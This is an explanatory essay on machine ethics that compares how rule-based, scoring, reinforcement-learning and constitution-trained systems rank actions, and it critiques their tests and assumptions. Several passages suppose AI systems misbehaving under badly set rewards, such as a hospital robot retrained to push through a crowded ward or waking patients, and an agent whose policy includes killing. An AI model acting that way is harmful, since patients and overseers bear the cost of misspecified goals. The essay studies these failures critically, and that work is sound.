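| Warn her that it will tell an overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
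| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Go and wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Charge its battery | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Engage her | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Remind her again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 6 |

A machine that added the scores would rate warning her, waiting for a task and charging its battery equally, but the value-driven agent warns her. It ranks warning above waiting and charging because of a clause that favors an action scoring at least 1 point higher on preventing harm, as long as the action isn't much worse on commitments or doing good, and is no worse at getting an immobile patient to move. The clause doesn't include autonomy, so notifying the overseer also ranks above waiting, even though its total score is lower. Warning her then ranks above notifying because it intrudes less.

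Doubling the weight on harm would also make a sum rank the warning first here. A designer can usually find weights that fit one situation, but problems arise when the same weights must also fit the next one, as they had to with the antibiotic and the chemotherapy.

To let the robot explain its ranking, Liao and colleagues translate the scores and clauses into arguments that can defeat one another. A nurse who asks why the robot isn't charging can then learn that warning the patient does more to prevent harm, and which clause supports this. They treat two actions as equally good if each beats the other under some clause. Under the same rule, a car would rank swerving around the pedestrian as no better ethically than not swerving.

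The same method applies to contradictory sensor readings. If the battery reads both low and full, and the robot has information that the battery is faulty, it rejects the "full" reading. Resolving such contradictions matters for ethics because an error in one of the ten facts can change every score in the table. But the robot's explanation can only go back as far as the ethicist's judgements. It can report that warning a patient scores −1 on autonomy, but not why the score shouldn't be −3.

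### Choosing the moral theory as an input

Badea's MARS (Multi-valued Action Reasoning System), presented in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (2022), lets the user supply the moral outlook, whereas the Andersons' machines learn one principle from one set of verdicts. The user lists the actions and the values, and scores each action +1, 0 or −1 on each value. A "value" in MARS can be a consequence, a duty, a virtue or an intention, so the scores can cover more than outcomes. The user then sorts the values into layers, and no amount of gain in a lower layer can make up for a loss in a higher one.

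Badea illustrates this with an example from the literature on legal argument. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die without it. He can take some without permission from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic.

| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top layer, above Carla's, and takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer. If MARS adds the scores within each layer, the two lives total 0 whichever action he chooses. MARS then compares the property scores in a lower layer and recommends leaving the insulin, so whether Hal lives depends on who owns it.

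This result depends on treating the danger to Carla as equal to the danger to Hal. He will certainly die without insulin, but she may have plenty to spare. Badea allows finer scores, so suppose taking the insulin scores only −0.3 on Carla's life and leaving it scores +0.3. Taking it then scores 0.7 in the top layer and leaving it scores −0.7, so even the egalitarian Hal should take it. Unlike the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, MARS doesn't represent probabilities separately, so the user must include the risk in the scores. Finer scores also bring back the judge's problem from the last section, because the slightest difference in the top layer now outweighs everything below it.

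The user also chooses how MARS combines the scores. It can compare actions only on the most important value on which they differ, add up each layer with or without weights, or pick the action that goes against the fewest values. Badea considers this flexibility a strength and adds that someone can run the system backwards to find out which moral outlooks lead to a desired answer. That could help people see what their verdicts commit them to. It also makes MARS convenient for consequentializing, since someone who has already decided what Hal should do can adjust the layers until MARS picks that action.

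### Ruling out bad results

Wyner and colleagues use values to rule out actions, using the filter described in the first section. Their worked example has four possible results, and the agent's thresholds are 1 for a value Q and 2 for a value P. They describe this agent as having high requirements for Q and lower ones for P, but the threshold is higher for P. The last column of this table shows why the difference matters.

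| Result | Score on Q | Score on P | Q at least 1, P at least 2 | Q at least 2, P at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | Passes | Fails |

Their program code uses the thresholds in the fourth column, and they list p2, p3 and p4 as acceptable, so the mistake is in the description. Such a mistake is easy to make, and in a working system it would have replaced an acceptable result with an unacceptable one.

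The agent then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal without adding an unacceptable result. Suppose p1 is unacceptable but already true, and the agent wants p4. One plan for reaching p4 removes p1 along the way, a second leaves p1 alone, and a third brings p1 about again. The filter rejects only the third. Wyner and his co-authors also define a stricter version in which an action must remove any unacceptable result it depends on. The second plan still passes, because none of its actions depends on p1.

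The method is presented as a form of consequentialism. But consequentialists normally hold an agent responsible for bad results it could have removed, as Williams complained. The filter treats bad results an agent adds much more severely than those it leaves in place. This is closer to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which many opponents of consequentialism accept.

The filter also lets through any result that the agent has not assessed. The designers give such a result a question mark instead of a score, which never counts as below a threshold. A cautious designer would block unassessed results, at least for a robot that might do something nobody had thought of.

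### An equation for the right to life

Sean Sweeney, who works independently and without pay, has spent several years on what he calls an ethics calculator for advanced AI. In *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, he proposed that a machine should choose whatever decision maximises long-term value, which he defined partly in terms of supporting life and positive experiences. He later added rights, and gave the right to life this weight:

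w = 1,000,000 × (1 − hc) / (1 + 9,999h)

Here h is how far a person is in harm's way, from 0 for someone in no danger to 1 for someone who will be hurt unless somebody intervenes, and c is the person's share of the responsibility for being in harm's way. In *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI* (2024), Sweeney assigns a weight of 1 to letting a typical person die. So, counting only deaths, the machine may kill one person to save others only if the number of people it saves is greater than that person's w.

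The table gives w for people who bear no responsibility for the danger they are in (c = 0). For comparison, the last column gives the values on a straight line between the same two endpoints.

| h | Sweeney's equation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 90,917 | 999,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,902 | 990,001 |
| 0.1 | 999 | 900,010 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Sweeney's equation protects the healthy man at the surgeon's check-up, because five lives are far fewer than a million. But someone who is only 1 per cent in harm's way loses 99 per cent of that protection. The equation would allow a machine to kill that person to save 10,000 people, while the straight line would forbid it.

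There is an argument for a large gap between the ends of this curve, but it doesn't establish that the ratio should be 10,000 to 1 or what path the curve should take between them. If rights counted for little, people would live in fear of having theirs violated, and if they counted for too much, many would die for a small gain in security. It is also unclear how to measure whether a person is 1 per cent or 10 per cent in harm's way. Sweeney assigns h according to how easily someone could be put in danger, and expects to revise the numbers.

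Responsibility has little effect in the equation unless h is large. At h = 0.01, a fully responsible person has 99 per cent as much weight as a blameless one. At h = 1, the weight is 100 for a blameless person, 50 for someone half responsible and 0 for someone fully responsible.

Sweeney found that the equation missed some of his intuitions, particularly about people who endanger others. He therefore added levels of blame, each of which caps the weight of a person's life:

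| Blame | Highest weight |
|---|---|
| Knowingly ignoring normal safety rules | About 100,000 |
| Reckless disregard for life, or driving while highly distracted | About 3 |
| Bad intent in the moment | 0.01 |
| Premeditated bad intent | 0.001 |

He chose these by asking himself how many innocent people it felt right to let die before killing someone with that much blame. In one example, a highly distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and a machine can steer the car into a barrier, injuring the driver instead. The machine doesn't intervene for one pedestrian but does for four, because 4 exceeds the driver's cap of 3. If it assigns equal probability to the driver being reckless and to his meaning harm, it averages the two caps to get 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 1.5. It would then let one pedestrian be hit but intervene for two.

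Sweeney started from these verdicts, so they don't support the equation. Its results in other cases are a better test. Sweeney thinks it acceptable, as a last resort, to kill a villain who is exposing somebody to a risk of death of more than about one in 1,000. Since he works with expected deaths, he concludes that it would also be acceptable to kill a villain who exposed a million people to a one-in-a-billion risk of all dying together. Many people who accept his answer about the single victim will hesitate here. They might conclude that the risks don't add up in this way, or that their first answer was too quick, but they can't use the calculator to decide which.

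Sweeney calls himself a consequentialist, and he counts the damage that wrongdoing does to people's consciences as a consequence. He says he wants a framework that makes sense to him, which others could fill in with their own intuitions, and isn't yet looking for one that everyone can agree on. That is a modest and reasonable aim for a first attempt, but a machine that used his version would be acting from his perspective.

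### How the builders tested them

Most tests of these machines have checked whether a program gives an answer that somebody had already chosen.

| Design | Test | Who supplied the right answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | None reported in 2006 | Nobody | Any choice the user describes |
| MedEthEx | Four training cases and 14 others | The project's ethicist and two bioethicists' published views | One dilemma with two actions |
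| GenEth | 28 multiple-choice questions | Five ethicists | Four dilemmas |
| Value-driven agent | Worked example | The project's ethicist | Six actions in eldercare |
| MARS | Reproducing earlier results | Authors of earlier systems | Dilemmas from the literature |
| Wyner and colleagues' filter | Running their own examples | The authors | Four abstract results |
| Ethics calculator | A few scenarios | Sweeney | Idealised decisions |

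Some of these tests establish only that the software works. Wyner and colleagues wrote their filter in Prolog, a logic programming language, and it returned the same two acceptable plans that they had found by hand. That confirms their definitions are usable, which is all they needed, since they weren't proposing a moral machine. Sweeney compared the answers from the first version of his calculator with his own intuitions and found none that were wildly wrong, though he admitted checking very few cases. In *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator*, he released unfinished code and warned that it runs but nobody should trust its outputs.

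Badea gave MARS the inputs from earlier papers and reproduced their results by choosing a suitable way to combine the scores. This shows that MARS can express many moral outlooks. But if the tester picks the combining method that gives the expected answer, the test can't show that the answer is right. A stronger test would fix the layers and the method first, then use cases that played no part in choosing them.

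Anderson and Anderson tested their program, GenEth, by putting 28 questions to five ethicists and comparing their answers with the program's. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. Seventeen of the questions were also cases used to train the program, so only eleven were new.

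GenEth agreed with the majority of the ethicists on every question, whereas each of the four outside ethicists disagreed with the majority at least three times. Most of the disagreement was about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons thought a machine was less likely to be used in such cases.

They expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. They may be right, because an ethicist who reads a story is not answering quite the same question as a program that receives a row of scores. But a robot on a ward has to work out the scores from the situation on its own, and the test did not measure how well it could do that.

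## Machines that learn the values of actions

GenEth needs somebody to turn each story into scores first, whereas a machine that learns its scores might start from the story itself. Computer scientists call this a bottom-up approach, as opposed to the top-down approach of writing a theory into the machine. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They credit the distinction to a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose ideas recur throughout those papers.

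A machine can learn to score actions from what people have written, from judgements they give when asked, or from a reward that follows each action. The scores measure different things depending on the source.

### The moral direction in BERT

In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) looked for moral scores in ordinary text. BERT is a language model that learned mainly from Wikipedia. The version they used had not been given any moral scores. It turns any sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

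They put 65 simple actions, such as "smile", "steal" and "travel", into questions like "Should I …?" and averaged the vectors for each action. They then used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the line along which the 65 vectors differ most. A new phrase gets a score according to where it falls on that line:

m = u · (x − x̄)

Here x is the phrase's vector, x̄ is the average of the 65 vectors, and u is a vector of length 1 that points along the line. The method finds the line but cannot determine which end is good. Verbs like "smile" landed at the negative end and verbs like "murder" at the positive end, so a negative m means approval. (The same paper also uses an older score, which measures how much closer a question lies to "yes" than to "no". On that score, approval is positive.)

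The line captures some context. "Kill" scores 7.4, "kill people" 8.9 and "kill time" −2.3, where higher scores are worse. But "help old people" scores only −1.8, so a machine that picked the action with the lowest score would choose killing time over helping old people. "Harm animals" (7.9) scores worse than "harm people" (7.3), and "divorce my wife" (5.5) worse than "lie to my wife" (3.6). "Travel to Germany" scores 3.0 and "travel to United States" −0.5. Schramowski and his co-authors thought this difference might reflect historical material in Wikipedia.

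These errors suggest that the line partly measures how pleasant an action sounds. One of the paper's main results is that BERT's yes-or-no scores correlate at 0.88 with a separate measure of whether a verb has good or bad associations, compared with 0.73 for an older model. That measure uses word lists from psychological tests of pleasant and unpleasant associations, and the unpleasant list includes "cancer", "sickness" and "poverty". The correlation is weak evidence of a moral compass, because an unpleasant action can still be good, such as sitting with a dying friend. The same measure also put "exculpate" (to clear someone of blame) among the things not to do, because the word tends to appear near words for wrongdoing.

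### Asking people for verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from people's judgements about everyday situations. A user types in an action and Delphi returns a verdict, such as "it's okay". It handles context better than the line in BERT. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi rates ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, both in general and on a workday, but as acceptable if the user is in a meeting.

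The 90 per cent in that title is high for a program that accepts any phrase. If disagreements fell at random, a machine that made 20 such judgements a day would agree with people on all of them only about one day in eight (0.9²⁰ is about 0.12). But Delphi's disagreements follow patterns. Its developers found that it struggles with unlawful acts, and gave the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

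Some of Delphi's verdicts are hard to explain by any principle. Nautilus found that it rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi rated it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist verdicts from it within days of its release. The institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", but soon added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept. The project's latest paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), calls it an experiment.

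Agreement with people measures how well Delphi copies the group that supplied the judgements. If most of that group were wrong about something, a perfect copy would be wrong about it too. Delphi also judges actions without choosing between them. A designer could turn it into the mechanism in claim B by building a machine that asks Delphi about every available action and picks the one it rates highest. But a verdict of "it's okay" for both $15,000 and $15 million would not help the machine choose between them.

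### A separate reward for ethics

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to choose. The machine tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard aim, which is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The learned value of an action therefore includes what it leads to. A care robot can discover that it should charge its battery now, which earns nothing, because a flat battery would stop it from helping anyone in the evening. In the value-driven agent, an ethicist's examples had to settle how charging scores.

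Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, first state a moral value formally and then build it into the machine's rewards. One reward function, R₀, covers the machine's task. The ethical reward has two parts, R_N, which penalises breaking a moral norm, and R_E, which rewards praiseworthy acts. The machine learns from the combination

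R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

with a weight w large enough that the policy with the highest total is also the best one ethically.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies and has only three policies. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Task | Ethics | Total, w = 5 | Total, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through a crowded ward | 100 | −2 | 90 | 60 |
| Go round the ward | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Stay in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

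At w = 5 the robot pushes through the ward, and at any weight above 10 it goes round. It never stays in the storeroom, because that policy is no better ethically and delivers nothing. To beat an unethical policy, w has to be greater than

(task reward gained by being unethical) ÷ (ethical reward lost)

The minimum weight for pushing through the ward is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. A policy of brushing past one patient, with a task score of 95 and an ethics score of −0.1, would raise the minimum to 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150, so the minimum is set by small wrongs that bring large benefits.

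If there are finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many fixed policies to compare, so some finite weight is large enough for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states that a suitable weight exists if at least one ethical policy exists. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the designer uses the smallest weight that works.

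A finite weight is enough here because the designer knows everything that could be at stake and sets the weight to exceed it. The guarantee holds only for the environment used to calculate the weight, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that no finite weight can reproduce an absolute ban. If the hospital later makes deliveries ten times as valuable and keeps w at 20, pushing through the ward scores 1,000 − 40 = 960, compared with 800 for going round, and a robot retrained on these rewards will push through.

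The theorem also requires the machine to learn a policy close enough to the best one, and it has not done so while it is still experimenting. An "ethical" policy here means only one that scores highest on R_N + R_E. People wrote those functions, so the machine learns to behave well by their standards but cannot learn that the standards are mistaken. If they forgot to penalise waking patients, the robot may wake them every night and still count as ethical under the theorem.

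Some designs also learn part of the standard for judging actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes two systems by Chaput. In AJAR, judging programs use formal arguments to assess each action against moral values, and a learner trains on their assessments. LAJIMA sorts ethical dilemmas into categories and prompts the user for a preference when a dilemma falls into an unfamiliar one. The user then settles one kind of conflict at a time instead of choosing every weight in advance.

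### When a reward is a moral reason

Designers who call a reward "ethical" rarely explain what the number stands for. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, try to explain it using metanormative theory, which studies what normative concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" mean and how they relate. They argue that a reward cannot represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either right or wrong. On their view, an act is right when it belongs to the best policy. Charging the battery can therefore be right even if it lowers the robot's reward at the time.

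A reward could represent a moral reason, with a positive reward counting for an action and a negative one against it. But an action usually has several reasons for and against it, and a single number cannot show them separately. Reasons also differ in kind, as a promise and a threat of injury do, and Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons are mere numbers that can always be added.

The other possibility is that the reward represents how good an action is, which has a similar problem. Going for a run is good for one's health and bad because it hurts, but a single reward allows the run to be good or bad in only one respect. Whichever the reward represents, the machine also needs a reward function for morality alone, because an action that serves its own goal may be morally wrong.

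Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to three existing designs. In 2016 Abel and colleagues described an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and it can ask someone first. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong guess earns 0 and asking doesn't reduce the reward, then the average reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. Abel and colleagues call asking first the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that this policy includes killing three people whenever the answer is "kill", so by the design's own standard killing them would then be morally best. They allow that the example may be a joke. It at least shows that an agent can handle uncertainty about its moral reward perfectly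 and still have a terrible moral reward.

In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues built a program to play the video game Pac-Man. From demonstrations in which Pac-Man left the ghosts alone, it inferred a reward function that would explain this behaviour, with a penalty of about 0.97 for eating a ghost. One policy was trained on this function, another was trained to score as many points as possible, and a controller switched between them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned rewards mix the aims of the game with the moral penalty, so nothing in the program represents morality alone and there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral. This objection is persuasive about explanation but less so about behaviour, because Pac-Man can reliably spare the ghosts even if no one can separate the moral penalty from the other rewards.

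They prefer the design of Rodriguez-Soto's group. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends that design to several moral values, each with its own reward function, so an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. But the values have a fixed order, and the machine satisfies the highest before it considers the next. Knoks and Slavkovik object that, as in Ross's cases, someone's welfare may matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another. No fixed order of the two values can give both answers.

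The group also treats success at the machine's own task as one of the ethical values. It never ranks first, but it can rank above other values, and Knoks and Slavkovik say that the machine then learns to act immorally. Scheffler's prerogative, which lets people give their own projects extra weight, doesn't seem to justify this ranking. It protects people who would otherwise have to give up their projects for others' benefit, and it is hard to see why a hospital's delivery schedule should have the same protection.

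### Reward models and written constitutions

Language models that answer questions also learn from rewards. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r from which these choices can be predicted:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

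If answer A scores 1 more than answer B, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores 2 more, the chance is 88 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much at once.

Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predictions the same, so a score of zero has no particular meaning and a positive score does not mean that an answer is good. The gap between two scores measures how often people prefer one answer to the other, not how much better it is. If 95 per cent of people prefer an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, the gap is about 2.9. If only 55 per cent prefer telling a dying patient the truth to keeping it from her, the gap is about 0.2, although this choice matters far more. The score also combines accuracy, tone, helpfulness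 and harm in one number, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to the Pac-Man program applies here too.

A constitution here is a written list of principles for the model. In the method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a model first uses the principles to criticise and rewrite an answer. Developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers, and this stage involves no scores. In the next stage, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons as it would from comparisons made by people.

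So claim B describes part of how such models learn better than it describes what they do afterwards. A finished model normally builds one answer piece by piece, using probabilities that training has shaped, rather than listing possible answers, scoring each one and picking the highest. Developers can add a scoring step by having the model write several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest.

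### Four constitutions compared

Knoks and Slavkovik criticise training on human feedback because a machine's moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments and because the machine can justify its actions only by saying that it maximised the reward. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested how well training with a constitution carries over. They used only the stage in which a model imitates rewritten answers, so their results do not depend on a reward model.

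The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one deontological and one virtue-ethical. The fourth, for a "subordinate" agent, required the model to take its goals from humans. A larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's harmful answers according to each constitution.

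Each trained model learned from 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many topics for the "broad" models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" models. The researchers tested every model on 240 harmful requests, five times each. They also asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as that it has duties it must uphold whatever the consequences. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the answers. Before the constitutional training, 92.1 per cent of the answers to harmful requests were harmful.

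| Constitution | Harmful answers: broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Agreement with own theory: before | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-ethical | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

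Training on one topic helped with others. The models trained only on harassment gave harmful answers to between 32 and 44 per cent of requests about chemical and biological dangers, down from 98 per cent, even though that topic had been removed from the training examples. This counts against the stronger form of Knoks and Slavkovik's first complaint, at least for this kind of training, but even the best of these models gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests.

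The best constitution depended on the training examples. The virtue-ethical model was the safest after broad training, and the consequentialist one after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test constitutions on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

They also conclude that the models acquired the outlooks of their constitutions and did not just become better behaved overall. The consequentialist model is the best evidence for this. After broad training, its agreement with utilitarian statements rose from 61 to 82 per cent, and its agreement with deontological ones fell from 63 to 13 per cent. The broad deontological model is weaker evidence, because it agreed with deontological statements exactly as often as before and differed mainly in rejecting utilitarian ones. The virtue-ethical model had almost no room to improve. The broad subordinate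 model agreed with deferential statements less often than before, mostly because it avoided taking a position.

A model that agrees with a statement also may not act on it. When the larger model rewrote an answer about ruining a colleague's reputation, the result was a refusal under every constitution, but for different reasons. The consequentialist version warned of harm and lost trust, and the deontological version cited the colleague's dignity and rights. The small models trained on answers like these, so they may have learned how a theory's supporters talk without learning to choose as they would. This is harder to settle because the test partly measures the reasons a model gives. When the consequentialist model endorsed developing virtues such as courage because they lead to good outcomes, the judge recorded disagreement with virtue ethics. A stronger test would use cases like the surgeon's,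 where the theories recommend different acts.

Del Pinal and his co-authors acknowledge that they used basic versions of the theories and only two narrow topics. They also used one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

### What learning adds and what it hides

A machine working on a hospital ward or a road probably has to learn at least some of its scores, because it will meet more situations than any ethicist can score in advance. MedEthEx covers 18 cases of a single dilemma, while Delphi gives a verdict on any action a user can describe. GenEth's car had no answer for the pedestrian until somebody thought of adding the case, but a reinforcement learner can come across such a case in simulation and learn what swerving leads to.

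Errors in learned scores are harder to find and correct. A nurse who disagrees with the value-driven robot can find the score she objects to and argue for a different one. But when BERT rates harming animals as worse than harming people, she has no single entry to dispute, because the score depends on all the text the model was trained on. McKinlay and colleagues point out more generally that it is difficult to determine how values influence an opaque system.

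Learned scores can also hide disagreement. If a reward model gives two answers nearly the same score, people may have found them equally good, or half may have found the first intolerable and the other half the second. Someone who uses the program Jeremy at least knows that she supplied the descriptions of pleasure and pain herself.

A constitution seems to solve part of this problem because anyone can read it, but readers can't always predict its effect on a model. The same ten deontological articles left one model's agreement with deontology at 63 per cent and raised another's to 96, depending on which harmful requests the researchers used as examples.

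## Whether different values, theories and people fit on one scale

A reward model gives every answer a single number, even if the people who compared the answers disagreed. The scoring formula likewise gives every action a single number, V(a). To produce that number, somebody has to combine different values, and often different moral theories and the interests of different people.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when numbers can represent a set of preferences. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the four conditions, which concern gambles, or options with uncertain outcomes:

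- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third gamble to both p and q doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Outcomes can be scored so that the better gamble always has the higher average score if preferences meet all four conditions, and only then. So someone who doubts that morality fits on one scale can look for reasonable moral judgements that break one of the conditions.

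### Values without a common measure

Two options aren't always equally good when neither seems better. Suppose a retired nurse has one free day a week, which she could spend sitting with hospice patients or teaching refugees to read. After careful thought, she can't call either better. The hospice then offers slightly longer visits, which would do the patients a little more good. If the shorter visits were exactly as good as teaching, the longer ones would have to be better than teaching. She still doesn't think they are, so the original options were not equally good.

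Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz gave a version of it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Numbers can't reproduce the nurse's judgements, because if neither of two numbers is higher, they are equal, and any increase in one makes it higher than the other.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that they may be comparable in a fourth way, which she called being "on a par". She asked whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. She then imagined a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the one before, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thought that one small step in the series could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, though neither is more creative and they are not equal. Critics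 point out that similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove. John Broome has suggested that in such cases it is vague which option is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

A single exact number misrepresents the nurse's options on any of these views. It would be right only if one option were in fact better, or the two were equal, and she didn't know which. Her ignorance is a plausible explanation when a choice has effects she can't foresee, but ignorance is less plausible in another of Chang's examples, where someone has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better.

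A designer can represent the nurse's judgements with a range of weights. Suppose the hospice scores 10 for comfort, teaching scores 10 for opportunity, and the weight on comfort can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on opportunity. Both totals then range from 4 to 6. Longer hospice visits that score 11 for comfort beat the shorter ones at every weight but beat teaching only at some, and they would have to score more than 15 to beat it at all of them. The same range would have settled the case of the refused pill, because reminding the patient later was at least as good as the alternatives at every weight in the range.

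A machine that uses such a range needs a rule for the cases the range leaves open. If the rule allows either option, the machine could give up the longer visits for teaching and then give up teaching for the shorter visits. Each exchange is permissible, but the machine ends up with a worse option than the one it started with. To prevent this, it has to keep a record of the options it has already turned down.

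In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes a standard reward function for a learning machine assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, even when one involves happiness and the other justice. They cite Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length.

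### Strict priorities

Some people think one value should always come before another, which is called a lexical ordering. A hospital might choose its delivery robot's routes this way, ranking them by safety and using speed only to break ties.

A single score can give one value strict priority over another if there are finitely many options. Suppose a designer wants to rank routes by safety and use speed only to break ties. If safety runs from 0 to 10 and speed from 0 to 99, both in whole numbers, the designer can use 100 × safety + speed. The slowest route at safety level 7 scores 700, and the fastest at level 6 scores 699.

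In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no single score can rank routes by safety first, with speed only breaking ties, if both quantities vary continuously. Suppose safety and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1. At every level of safety, the fastest route must score higher than the slowest, leaving a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, since every route at a higher level must score above every route at a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But there are more levels of safety than fractions, because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the points on a line.

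A digital computer stores only finitely many values, so Debreu's result doesn't prevent it from using one number. The practical problem is risk. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This preference violates continuity, and no finite penalty can represent it. A robot given a large finite penalty for the outcome would still accept a small enough risk of it, like the judge who gave a large finite penalty to punishing the innocent.

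Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences meeting the other three conditions can still be scored, but each score is a list of numbers compared in order. For the robot, Shakerinava and colleagues show that the list needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe followed by the expected reward. This represents the priority exactly, but, as with the layers in MARS, the slightest difference in risk outweighs everything else, so the robot may take an extra hour to reduce a risk by one in a billion.

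Some designs therefore allow a little slack. In an invented example, a robot chooses among three routes with risks of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, which take 30, 20 and 10 minutes respectively. It picks the fastest route whose risk is at most 1 in 10,000 above that of the safest available route, so it takes the 20-minute one. If the 30-minute route closes, the 20-minute route becomes the safest, and the robot switches to the 10-minute route, even though it would not have used the closed one. No fixed scores for the routes can produce both choices, just as none could reproduce the satisficing rule whose threshold depended on the best option.

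### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues, went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence as a whole.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be captured by a standard reward function, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. In another, an agent must choose each of two actions exactly once, and a simple case of fairness has the same structure.

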